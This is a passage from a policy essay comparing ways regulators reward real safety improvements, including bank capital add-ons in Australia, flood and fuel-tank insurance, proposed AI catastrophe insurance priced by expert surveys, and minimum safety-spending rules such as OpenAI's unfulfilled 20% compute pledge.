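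Migueis acknowledges that requiring extra capital after a large loss cannot protect the bank from that loss. But he argues that the prospect of the penalty encourages banks to hold enough capital beforehand, provided that managers see some chance of surviving the year. The penalty also requires banks that repeatedly underestimate their losses to hold more capital. He mentions other possible penalties, such as lower supervisory ratings, limits on growth or restrictions on pay, but thinks it would be hard to work out how much of each would offset a given amount of capital.

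This reply is weaker for rare disasters. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance lies beyond the 95th percentile, so a control that removes it barely changes the forecast. The bank's main reward for adding the control is avoiding the penalty that would follow the disaster. For the example bank, a €2.4bn loss would bring an uncapped penalty of about €84bn, far more than it could raise.

### Pricing AI risk by surveying experts

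*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a way to price harms too large for the firm that caused them or a private insurer to pay for. The US government would cover AI developers' liability for such disasters. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Size is measured by effective compute, the number of calculations in training adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are.

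The fee would depend on risk, unlike the fees in a similar American scheme for nuclear power. In that scheme, the government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so operators could not lower their fees by taking more care once they had designed the plant. For AI, a government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a regular survey, perhaps every year, would estimate how likely each type was. The respondents would include independent experts and the developers, because developers know things about their models that the government doesn't.

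A penalty for wrong forecasts can't keep these respondents honest. If the disaster never happens, nobody learns whether 1% was a better estimate than 0.1%, and if it does happen there may be no one left to collect a fine. Trout would instead pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

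ln(share of respondents who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

so an answer earns points if it is more common than people predicted. The average is a geometric mean, and respondents earn additional points for accurate predictions.

Suppose experts answer a survey on whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Those who have seen worrying evidence believe it does, and the others believe it doesn't. Everyone knows that the evidence has reached either 60% or 20% of experts, and that the two cases are equally likely.

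An expert who has seen the evidence takes this as a sign that many others have too. By Bayes' rule, she thinks there is a 75% chance that it has reached 60% of experts, and predicts that half of the respondents will answer yes. An expert who hasn't seen it puts that chance at one in three and predicts a third will answer yes. If everyone else answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

| | Yes | No |
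|---|---|---|
| Score if 60% have seen the evidence | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Score if 20% have seen it | −0.59 | +0.24 |
| Average score that an expert who has seen it expects | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Average score that an expert who hasn't seen it expects | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of expert expect to do best by answering truthfully. The expert who has seen the evidence expects the others to underestimate how many people share her view, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common.

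### Honesty about events that may never happen

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the disaster happens, so the rule can reward honesty about an event nobody will ever observe. But it rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not they are right. If the worrying evidence in the example is misleading, the experts who have seen it still earn the most by answering yes. Migueis's penalty, by contrast, would eventually expose a bank that was honestly mistaken about its ordinary losses.

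The rule also gives a respondent little reason to reveal something that no other respondent knows. If a developer alone has discovered that its new model is dangerous, it has no reason to think that other respondents share its view, so it doesn't expect "yes" to be more common than they predict. Yet Trout wants developers in the survey because they have private information.

Respondents benefit from honesty only if enough of the others are honest too. Developers have an incentive to understate the risk, since a lower estimate reduces their fees. Trout would require the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts, fine those who colluded, and reward whistleblowers. Respondents would not be allowed to run their own surveys just beforehand, because their predictions have to come from what they know about the risk.

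Trout suggests two ways to deal with a developer's own conflict of interest. One is for the government to make the payments for honest answers much larger. Suppose a lie would reduce a developer's fee by $10m but lower its score by an average of 0.30 points, as it would for the worried expert in the example. Each point would then have to be worth more than $33m to make the lie unprofitable. At that rate, an independent expert who honestly answered yes could lose almost $20m if few others had seen the evidence, so independent experts would need a much lower rate.

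Alternatively, the government could ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's fee. The developer would then gain nothing directly by understating the risk, but could still raise its competitors' fees by overstating the risk. Trout sees this incentive as useful because it makes it harder for developers to sustain an agreement to give low estimates, but it also gives them a new reason to lie.

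Even if respondents answer honestly, the survey may do little to reward an individual developer's safety work. Trout recommends that the fee depend on effective compute. One sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of it. If the government set the fee using only the answer to that question, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for training runs of the same size. Trout also mentions individualised fees. To set these, the survey would have to cover each developer separately, and the independent experts would need to know what each one had done to make its models safer.

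Another difficulty is that each developer would rather let the others pay for safety research that helps them all. Trout would use the fees to add public money to research projects that developers support, under a formula called quadratic financing. The formula sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. A project that receives $4m from one developer gets no public money, while one that receives $1m from each of four developers gets another $12m. As with the survey, developers could exploit the formula by colluding, for example by agreeing to contribute to each other's projects.

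Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing, although the available studies agree with the theory.

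## Relief for safety measures that an outsider has verified

A regulator can reward a safety measure as soon as an independent inspector confirms that it works. The firm then doesn't have to wait for years of lower losses. The regulator relies on the quality of the inspection rather than on a forecast that may never be tested.

In the first section's example, relief worth €10m a year left the bank €4m better off with a real fraud control and €9m better off with paperwork that cost €1m. If an inspector detects the fake with probability d, and the bank then loses the relief, the paperwork is worth an average of 10(1 − d) − 1, in millions of euros. The bank therefore prefers the real control only if the inspector catches more than half of fakes, or more than a quarter if the regulator also fines the bank €10m when it is caught.

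Inspectors can also wrongly reject controls that work. If that happens more than 40% of the time, the real control no longer pays.

### Discounts for flood protection

The simplest arrangement is a published schedule that gives each safety measure a fixed credit. The US government's National Flood Insurance Program has one, called the Community Rating System. Policyholders get a discount if their town or county does more to limit flood damage than the programme requires.

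According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Community Rating System*, a community can earn points for 19 activities, including informing the public, mapping and regulating the floodplain, reducing flood damage and giving warnings. Every 500 points raise the community by one class and add 5 percentage points to its discount on flood insurance premiums, up to 45% at 4,500 points.

Most of the activities are optional. According to a FEMA brochure for local officials, every participating community must keep elevation certificates, which record how high buildings stand, and those with repeated flood losses must also write a floodplain plan. FEMA reviews each community's work and assigns points using a manual, according to its *Community Rating System Discount Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Specialists from ISO, a company that supplies data to insurers, do much of the checking.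 Joining takes about 18 months, after which a community's class can change each April and October.

King County in Washington State has preserved more than 100,000 acres of open floodplain and is in Class 2, which carries a 40% discount. FEMA puts the average saving for policies in the county's high-risk zones at $650 a year. That implies a full premium of about $1,625, so a move to Class 1 would save these policyholders another $81 a year on average.

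The saving goes to policyholders, but the community pays for the flood protection. Suppose a town has 2,000 policies with an average premium of $1,000. Moving up one class saves its residents $100,000 a year, but the town government saves only the discount on its own buildings. Residents' savings give the council a reason to act only if it values them like savings in its own budget, or fears that residents will vote it out.

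The steps between classes distort the choice further. If the town has 1,400 points, a leaflet campaign worth 100 points moves it into the next class and earns the full $100,000, while a drainage project worth 90 points earns nothing until the town finds another ten. A town that has just entered a class gains nothing from its next few measures unless it goes on to reach the next class.

Communities can also earn points through low-cost activities. In the 2017 edition of FEMA's manual, the public-information activities were worth up to almost 1,000 points in total, about twice what a community needs for its first discount. An older fact sheet, also titled *Community Rating System*, reports that most communities enter at Class 9, the lowest class with a discount. This could be because they pick the easiest points first or because they are just starting out. A community's class alone doesn't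 show how it earned its points. Pierce County, which is also in Class 2, maintains more than 80 miles of levees and mails brochures to everyone who lives on its floodplain.

Some measures seem to reduce losses. Wesley Highfield and Samuel Brody (2013), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Local Mitigation Activities in Reducing Flood Losses*, compared insured losses across several hundred participating communities. Losses tended to be lower where communities had earned more points for requiring builders to raise houses above the expected flood level, or for keeping flood-prone land open. Other activities had no detectable effect.

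Communities choose their own measures, so part of the difference may come from other things that careful communities do. A comparison with communities outside the system would be even harder to interpret. When the older fact sheet was written, only 5% of the communities in the flood programme took part in the system, but they had more than 67% of the programme's policies.

FEMA has responded to the problem of easy points by requiring one of the more effective measures for advancement. Since 2021, a community has generally had to require new homes in high-risk zones to stand at least a foot above the expected flood level before it can enter Class 8, so it can no longer get there with leaflets alone. But an effective measure that the manual omits or undervalues still earns too few points until FEMA revises the manual.

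### Fuel tanks in Michigan

A private insurer can also inspect safety measures and reward them, and it loses money if it gives a discount to a customer who is still dangerous. The best evidence that this can reduce accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, most of which are at gas stations. Leaks can contaminate drinking water, and US law requires tank owners to show that they could pay for the cleanup.

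Many states set up funds that paid to clean up tank leaks in return for a fee that did not depend on risk, so an owner with a rusting tank paid the same as one with a new tank. Michigan ended its fund in the mid-1990s, and owners there had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) uses records of individual sites to compare leaks in Michigan before and after the switch with leaks in neighbouring states that kept their funds, such as Illinois. The switch reduced the number of leaks by more than 20%. Yin and colleagues estimate that it prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, avoiding more than $400m in clean-up costs and environmental harm. When the Cato Institute summarised the study, more than 30 states still ran funds.

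Cleaning up a leak cost $125,000 on average. Suppose an old tank has a 4% chance of leaking each year and a new one has a 1% chance. An insurer that charges only for expected clean-up costs would charge $5,000 a year for the old tank and $1,250 for the new one. If replacing the tank costs $30,000 and the owner's cost of capital is 10% a year, the owner pays $3,000 a year to save $3,750 in premiums. Under the state fund, the owner would save nothing and keep the old tank until it leaked.

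Yin and colleagues found that owners closed or replaced leak-prone tanks before an accident happened. A fall in recorded leaks could also mean that owners had become less willing to report them, as with employers who suppress injury claims, but the closures and replacements are hard to explain by underreporting alone. Because some of the improvement came from closures, Michigan also lost some storage capacity, just as Texas lost some small drillers.

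Mandatory insurance may work where fines and direct rules do not. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain that small owners can escape a fine through bankruptcy and may ignore safety rules that regulators rarely enforce. An owner who must buy insurance pays for the risk every year, before any leak and while still solvent.

### Whether insurers usually reduce risk

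Legal scholars disagree about how far the fuel-tank result applies elsewhere. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers often act as private regulators. Insurers set premiums by risk, inspect property, refuse cover to the careless and advise customers on how to avoid losses, and competition gives them a reason to do this cheaply.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often do little of this, because they lack the information or the incentive. An insurer that pays to find out which precautions work cannot easily keep the answer from its competitors, and a customer it has helped make safer can switch insurers the next year. Inspections also cost money, and an insurer can often protect itself more cheaply by capping payouts, raising the deductible or excluding the most dangerous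 risks. These steps limit the insurer's losses without making the harm less likely.

Insurers may not want total harm to fall. An insurer that charges 20% more than the claims it expects would earn $20m a year from an industry with $100m of claims, but only $10m if claims halved. A single insurer still gains if its customers have fewer accidents than it priced for, but only until competition or the next renewal lowers the premium.

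Evidence from insurance for company directors supports Abraham and Schwarcz. For *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in that market and found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered or help them avoid lawsuits. The insurers tried to charge riskier companies more, but the premium was too small a part of a large company's costs to change how it was run.

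Insurers have avoided some of these obstacles. American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new models, so no single insurer has to pay for research that benefits its competitors. Fuel-tank owners already knew that new tanks leaked less than old ones, so their insurers didn't have to teach them how to prevent leaks, only to set a price that made replacement worthwhile.

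The Michigan result therefore seems most likely to hold where accidents are common enough for insurers to price the risk, insurers can cheaply identify who is at risk, and the law requires everyone to buy cover. A large bank's risk culture meets none of these conditions very well, so regulators who want to reward improvements in it have had to rely more on judgement.

### Capital add-ons in Australia

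A capital add-on is extra capital that a supervisor requires one firm to hold because of that firm's weaknesses. The supervisor can later remove it. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has used add-ons on several large banks since 2018. Australia does not apply the internal loss multiplier, but APRA can decide to raise or lower an individual bank's requirement.

| Date | Bank | Add-on after the decision | Main reason |
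|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Commonwealth Bank | A$1bn | Findings of an official inquiry |
| July 2019 | Westpac | A$500m | Weaknesses in its self-assessment |
| July 2019 | ANZ | A$500m | Weaknesses in its self-assessment |
| December 2019 | Westpac | A$1bn | New concerns about risk governance |
| November 2020 | Commonwealth Bank | A$500m | Progress on repairs |
| September 2022 | Commonwealth Bank | None | Repairs complete and judged lasting |
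| July 2024 | Westpac | A$500m | Progress on repairs |
| August 2024 | ANZ | A$750m | New misconduct and little improvement |
| April 2025 | ANZ | A$1bn | Weaknesses throughout the bank |
| October 2025 | Westpac | None | Repairs complete and judged lasting |

Commonwealth Bank's add-on followed an inquiry into a series of incidents that had damaged its reputation. The inquiry panel found that years of financial success had made the bank complacent (APRA, 2018). Senior managers were slow to deal with problems, pay hardly fell when customers were harmed, and the system for managing operational risk "worked better on paper than in practice".

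The bank signed an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise to its regulator, APRA. It had 60 days to agree a plan that answered each of the inquiry's 35 recommendations, with a deadline and a responsible executive for every action. Progress on the plan would affect executives' pay, and an independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months. According to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA to implement all recommendations of APRA's Prudential Inquiry* (2018), the bank could apply for relief from all or part of the add-on once it could demonstrate compliance.

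The A$1bn add-on raised the bank's risk-weighted assets by A$12.5bn and lowered its ratio of common equity to those assets from 10.4% to 10.1%. The bank would have needed about A$1.3bn more common equity to restore the old ratio. If capital costs 10% a year, as in the earlier examples, the add-on cost about A$130m a year.

The reviewer was Promontory, a consulting firm owned by IBM. In November 2020 its latest report found significant progress, and APRA's own checks of risk management, pay and culture supported that view. APRA (2020) halved the add-on but said that the bank still had much to do to extend the improvements across the group. Commonwealth Bank (2021) said it finished its plan in September 2021, after 13 reports from Promontory. APRA (2022) removed the rest of the add-on a year later, once it was satisfied that the improvements would last.

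Westpac took longer to have its capital add-on removed. APRA imposed the first A$500m after the bank's own assessment found weaknesses, and the second A$500m a few months later over its risk governance. The bank signed an undertaking in December 2020 and had Promontory review its repairs. APRA halved the add-on in July 2024 (APRA, 2024) and removed the rest in October 2025, again after a further period of checks (APRA, 2025). The final release lowered Westpac's risk-weighted assets by A$6.25bn and raised its common equity ratio by about 0.17 percentage points, according to Reuters' *Australian regulator removes $324 million capital add-on on Westpac* (2025).

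### Why ANZ's add-on doubled

ANZ had the same A$500m capital add-on as Westpac in July 2019 and began a repair programme, but five years later APRA had seen no significant improvement. The bank had also misreported its bond trading to the government's debt office in 2022 and 2023, and had taken action over employees' behaviour in its markets business. APRA raised the add-on to A$750m (APRA, 2024).

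APRA placed the burden of proof on the bank. APRA's *Prudential Concerns and Supervisory Requirements* (2024), a letter to ANZ, explains that the bank had not shown the regulator enough progress to justify any reduction in its capital add-on. When APRA (2025) raised the add-on to A$1bn, it acknowledged that ANZ had introduced a new group-wide risk framework, but concluded that completing the existing programme would not fix the wider weaknesses.

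ANZ signed an undertaking and commissioned another investigation into the causes. The investigators found that staff were reluctant to challenge one another, that a "good news culture" affected reports to senior committees, and that the bank often carried out projects mechanically, without lasting results. ANZ (2026) reported that APRA approved a new repair plan in November 2025.

The plan has 151 activities, each to design a change, put it into practice or make it permanent. Promontory's *Independent Review of Australia and New Zealand Bank's Root Cause Remediation Plan* (2026) judged it on track at the end of March 2026. By then ANZ had submitted two design activities for review, and Promontory had accepted one as complete. However, the bank's own status report rated one of the seven workstreams red and four amber. In September 2026 the rating agency Morningstar DBRS (2026) called the financial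 effect of the penalty manageable and was still monitoring the remediation.

ANZ expects to spend about A$150m on the plan, according to Retail Banker International. If capital costs 10% a year, removing a A$1bn add-on would save at least A$100m a year and cover the cost of the plan in about 18 months. The bank's chairman said he wanted the add-on gone "as quickly as possible", according to InvestorDaily. The original A$500m add-on was a weaker incentive because it cost roughly A$50m a year, less than 1% of the more than A$6bn that ANZ earned in 2024. But money may not have been the main obstacle, since the investigators' findings suggest that the bank didn't know how to make its repairs last.

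### What an add-on rewards

Commonwealth Bank got its relief sooner than it would have under the internal loss multiplier, but it still waited about two and a half years for half of it and almost four and a half for the rest. At a discount rate of 10%, these waits reduced the value of the relief from A$1.3bn to about A$940m. The bank could also see what it had to do to earn the relief, which it couldn't have learned from a ten-year average of losses.

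However, APRA changed the three banks' add-ons in crude steps of A$250m, A$500m or A$1bn, and in its announcements it gave reasons for the amounts but no formula. A bank therefore can't work out how much capital a particular fraud control would save. Its add-on may stay the same through the first hundred repairs, then fall by A$500m after the one that convinces the supervisor.

The reward also stops once a bank's controls meet APRA's expectations, so Westpac gains no further relief from exceeding them. A bank that never had an add-on gets no relief for better controls either, although it still has a reason to avoid getting one. APRA has kept that threat credible by imposing A$50m add-ons on smaller banks. Bendigo and Adelaide Bank received one in December 2025 for weak controls against money laundering (Cowell Clarke, *Bendigo Bank Capital Add-on*, 2026), and ING's Australian bank received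 one in 2026 for overstating its liquidity for years (Martin, *APRA slaps ING with capital add-on over liquidity failures*, 2026).

An add-on can also discourage honesty. After the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, APRA asked the largest institutions to assess themselves for the same weaknesses. Capital Brief's *APRA removes Westpac's $500m capital overlay after risk management overhaul* reports that Westpac, ANZ and National Australia Bank each received a A$500m add-on for problems the assessments uncovered. APRA could hardly ignore these problems, but the next bank that assesses itself will know that a frank answer may cost it A$50m a year. A supervisor could reduce this problem by charging much more for weaknesses a bank hid than for those it disclosed.

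It is also unclear how much the capital add-ons themselves contributed. The banks faced public criticism, executive pay cuts and binding undertakings to APRA at the same time, and APRA had chosen them because they had serious problems. No comparable group of banks had the undertakings without the add-ons.

### Who checks the repairs

The three Australian banks all hired the same reviewer, Promontory, and paid it themselves. APRA must approve the scope of the review at ANZ, but a reviewer may still worry that being too strict will lose it future work. ANZ had hired Promontory before, in 2022. According to Capital Brief, the firm first told the bank to overhaul its repair programme, but then gave positive reports on its progress during the bond-trading scandal. ANZ hired it again in 2025.

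In January 2026 Promontory also reviewed whether Commonwealth Bank had kept up the improvements that Promontory itself had approved in 2021 and 2022, and concluded that it had. Promontory notes in its *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) that it relied on the bank to provide complete and accurate information, and that the bank checked a draft for factual errors. Promontory argues that customers' outcomes are a better test of success than new processes and documents, but its published summary contains no figures on customers' losses or complaints.

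These arrangements don't show the reviews were wrong. Promontory knew the banks well, and a new reviewer would have needed time to learn how they worked. But if a reviewer finds that its own earlier approval was mistaken, it has to admit an error as well as criticise a client. Paying the reviewer from a levy that APRA collects, or using a different firm for the later review, would weaken both conflicts of interest.

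APRA made its own checks before it released any capital, which limited the damage that a lenient reviewer could do. Positive reports earned ANZ no relief. APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking Varied* (2025) requires more than finished tasks to end the current review. The reviewer must conclude that ANZ has reached the intended standard and has ways to make the improvements last. Promontory has recommended that the bank's risk department test whether each completed repair has reduced risk.

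APRA was slower to punish a lack of progress than to withhold rewards. It left ANZ's add-on at A$500m for five years and raised it only after the misconduct in the markets business came to light. Increasing an add-on automatically when a bank missed its deadlines would put more pressure on the bank, but might also lead it to rush the repairs or mark them complete too early.

### The cap on Wells Fargo's growth

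The US Federal Reserve imposed a much more expensive penalty on Wells Fargo, whose staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 it capped the bank's total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. To have the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, carry them out, have an outside firm review the results, and satisfy the Federal Reserve.

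The annual cost of an asset cap grows the longer the cap stays in place, unlike that of a fixed add-on. If Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 3% a year and earned 1% a year on the extra assets, the cap's annual cost would have been about $0.6bn after one year and $4.5bn after seven. Over those seven years, its competitor JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion of assets to about $4 trillion.

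Even the cap did not produce quick repairs. The original order called for the outside review by the end of September 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lift the cap until June 2025. In 2021 another regulator, the OCC, fined the bank $250m for moving too slowly to fix its treatment of mortgage customers. The delay may have come partly from the difficulty of changing a bank with more than 200,000 employees and partly from a supervisor reluctant to release the bank too soon. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed because supervisors keep most of their assessments confidential.

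The cap also restricted lending that had nothing to do with the bank's misconduct. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve relaxed it so that Wells Fargo could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. An add-on restricts such lending less, because a bank that can raise capital can keep lending. But a bank can hold the extra capital indefinitely, as ANZ did for years, while a capped bank falls further behind its competitors every year until it convinces its supervisor.

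## Rules that fix how much must be spent on safety

ANZ expects to spend about A$150m on its repairs, but APRA will lower the bank's capital requirement only once it believes the repairs have worked. Under a spending floor, ANZ would satisfy the regulator by spending the A$150m, whether or not the repairs worked. Several groups want AI developers to devote a minimum share of their resources to safety, and OpenAI once promised to do so. No jurisdiction appears to have made such a share compulsory.

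### Calls and laws

The best-known call for a minimum share comes from 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found modern AI. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024), they ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety. They describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, but the two amounts would be equal only if the remaining third went to something else.

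Bengio and colleagues ask companies and funders to spend the one-third share, but do not ask for a law that sets it. They do want governments to require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They would count a wide range of research toward that share, including work on honesty, bias, dangerous capabilities, defences against cyberattacks and the inner workings of AI models.

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, proposed a legal minimum for safety research in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Developers would at first have to use perhaps 5% of their compute, the processing power of their AI chips, for this research. The government could later raise the minimum to 25% and require developers to use another 70% to serve outside customers, leaving 5% for capabilities work.

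The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers a rule that would let companies spend what they liked until they automated their own AI research in ways that crossed a risk threshold. The government would then encourage them to move resources from the risky activities to safety research or to new applications of existing AI.

Three existing laws regulate what AI developers do and disclose, but none sets a minimum budget for safety. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce the risks. In a proposal for a federal law, OpenAI says the two state laws and Illinois's SB 315 share core requirements that Congress should adopt.

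Voluntary agreements also don't fix the amount. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and independent audits. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research or mention which other uses that compute should be taken from.

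### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both team leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

Six people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that the team never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

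Kahn's sources were anonymous, but others have supported their account in public. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024) told the US Senate that the OpenAI team's leaders and many key researchers had left after struggling to get the resources they needed. Tech Brew cites a *New Yorker* report that the team got only around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

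Part of the problem was that nobody had defined the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise, and that its compute then doubled annually. On the generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year, so its share of the company's compute would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, when the company would have 800 units. If the team got 5 units a year, its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

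In 2024, five senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would keep its promise to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would, and that the 20% would go to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). "Safety-related research" could include the work of many other teams, so OpenAI could keep this version of the promise without giving anything more to the researchers it had first promised to support.

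A regulator would enforce a legal minimum on safety spending, but would still have to decide what counts as safety, which year's compute to measure, and whether an hour on an old chip counts as much as an hour on a new one.

### What a floor counts

Someone who enforces a spending floor sees a single reported total, which is made up of

useful spending + relabelled spending + wasted spending

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $900m, of which $60m pays for useful safety work. A new law requires it to spend a third of the budget, or $300m, on safety. The developer might report the following.

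| Reported as safety | Amount | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work it did already | $60m | None |
| Capability work under a new label | $120m | None |
| New projects that work | $80m | Lower |
| New projects that achieve nothing | $40m | None |

Reported spending has risen by $240m, but only $80m of the increase makes anyone safer. Another $120m is relabelled work that the developer would have done anyway, so it uses no extra resources. The remaining $40m is waste, and it takes up researchers and chips that could have done something useful.

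Now suppose the developer puts $140m into useful safety spending and finds a way to get the same protection for $100m. Without a spending floor, it would save $40m. With the floor, it must spend the $40m on something else that counts as safety. If it has another good project, the public gains. If it doesn't, the money is wasted, and the developer has no financial reason to look for cheaper methods in future.

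One useful effect of setting the floor as a share of the budget is that it discourages developers from racing ahead. A developer that must spend a third of its budget on safety has to add $1 of safety spending for every $2 it adds to other research, so expanding its capability research costs 50% more. But the developer pays the same whether the extra safety spending achieves a lot or nothing.

### Why effort follows the measure

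Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* why rewarding something measurable can make people neglect everything else. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. If the tasks compete for the same time and energy, a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second.

The best bonus for each unit of the measured task is

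α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. C is the worker's cost of effort, and its subscripts mark second derivatives. Each extra unit of effort on the first task therefore displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units on the second. The rest of the denominator reduces the bonus if the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

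If the measurement is exact, as it nearly is for money spent, the best bonus is B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, which is the value of a unit of measured effort minus the value of the other work it displaces. Suppose a unit of measured effort is worth 1 to the employer and displaces half a unit of the other task. If a unit of the other task is also worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If it is worth 2, the best bonus is zero, and any positive bonus does harm. Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job. Their best-known example is a teacher who gets a bonus for test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

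A spending floor resembles a bonus that stops once the firm reaches the minimum. It measures what an AI developer spends on safety, but not whether the developer delays a release, limits who can use a model, or takes a bad test result seriously. These steps can cost a developer a lot of revenue, but they don't appear in its accounts as safety spending. According to the registration statement that Gan cites, Anthropic has delayed some releases so that its safety measures could keep pace. The lost sales would not count toward a floor. If its managers treat safety as a single cost to keep within limits, a higher floor might even lead them to delay less.

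### A floor that pulled some firms down

India has required its larger companies to spend money on social projects, such as education and health care, since April 2014. A company must spend at least 2% of its average net profit over the previous three years if it has a net worth of 5bn rupees, sales of 10bn rupees or a net profit of 50m rupees. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why.

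Dharmapala and Khanna (2018), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, used these thresholds to compare companies the law covered with those it did not, before and after it took effect. Companies that had been spending less than 2% increased their social spending, as the government intended. But large companies that had been spending more than 2% reduced theirs.

A regulator who looked only at the firms below the floor would overestimate the law's effect if firms above it cut their spending. Suppose five equally profitable companies raise safety spending from 1% to 2% of profit while a sixth lowers it from 6% to 3%. The five add five percentage points in total and the sixth cuts three, which cancels more than half of the gain.

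Generous companies may have cut back because their spending impressed people less. Before the law, a company that spent 4% of its profit on schools stood out from its competitors. Afterwards, half of that spending looked like mere compliance. The official figure may also have helped finance directors argue that 2% was enough. AI developers that now spend heavily on safety to attract cautious customers and idealistic researchers could likewise cut back if the required minimum were low.

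### A floor that rewarded higher costs

Since 2011, the Affordable Care Act has required American health insurers to spend at least 80% of premiums on medical claims and improvements in care, or 85% for plans they sell to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. Congress wanted to stop insurers from keeping too much for profit and administration.

An insurer below the minimum gains nothing by keeping medical costs down. If it collects $100 in premiums and pays $70 in claims, it refunds $10 and keeps $20. If claims rise to $80, it refunds nothing and still keeps $20. It therefore has no reason to bargain harder with hospitals or question unnecessary tests. The developer with the cheaper method faced the same problem, because it had to spend the $40m it saved.

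Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019) tested this in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* by comparing insurers that were far below the minimum when the rule began with insurers that already met it. Claims rose almost one-for-one with how far an insurer was below the minimum. The increase was 7% in the individual market and 2% in the group market. Premiums did not change.

Customers may have benefited, since higher claims can mean more treatment as well as higher prices for the same treatment. But the insurers met the floor mostly by spending more on claims, while the law's supporters had hoped for lower premiums. A safety floor has no premium to lower, so its supporters want the extra spending. They still have to worry about what it buys, and an AI developer's safety research is much harder to judge than a hospital bill.

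### A threshold that firms met partly on paper

The best measurement of relabelling comes from China, which taxes most companies' profits at 25% but those of approved high-technology companies at 15%. To qualify for the lower rate, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development. Since 2008 that minimum has been 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

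The reward for reaching the threshold can be large. A medium-sized company with sales of 100m yuan, taxable profits of 8m and research spending of 3.5m could spend another 0.5m on research, which would bring its research spending to 4% of sales and save it about 0.8m in tax each year. It could also get the same saving without doing any more research, by reclassifying 0.5m of ordinary administrative expenses as research.

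Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, examined companies' tax records and found that far more companies than expected reported research spending just above the threshold for their size, and few reported spending just below it. Other administrative expenses dropped at the same threshold, which suggests that some companies had relabelled these expenses as research. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of companies' decisions to these patterns and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

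The other three-quarters was real and useful. In the same model, doubling a company's research would raise its productivity by 9%. Chen and colleagues found that the policy would be worth its cost if the research brought even modest benefits to other companies, and that a threshold works better than a tax credit where relabelling is common. One advantage of a threshold is that a company gains nothing by relabelling more than it needs to reach it, whereas a credit pays for every yuan relabelled.

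The 24.2% figure depends on the model used to estimate it and can't simply carry over to AI. Chinese companies had to pass off office running costs as research, which an auditor might notice. AI developers would only have to label one kind of research as another, which is probably harder to detect because the same people often do both on the same chips.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

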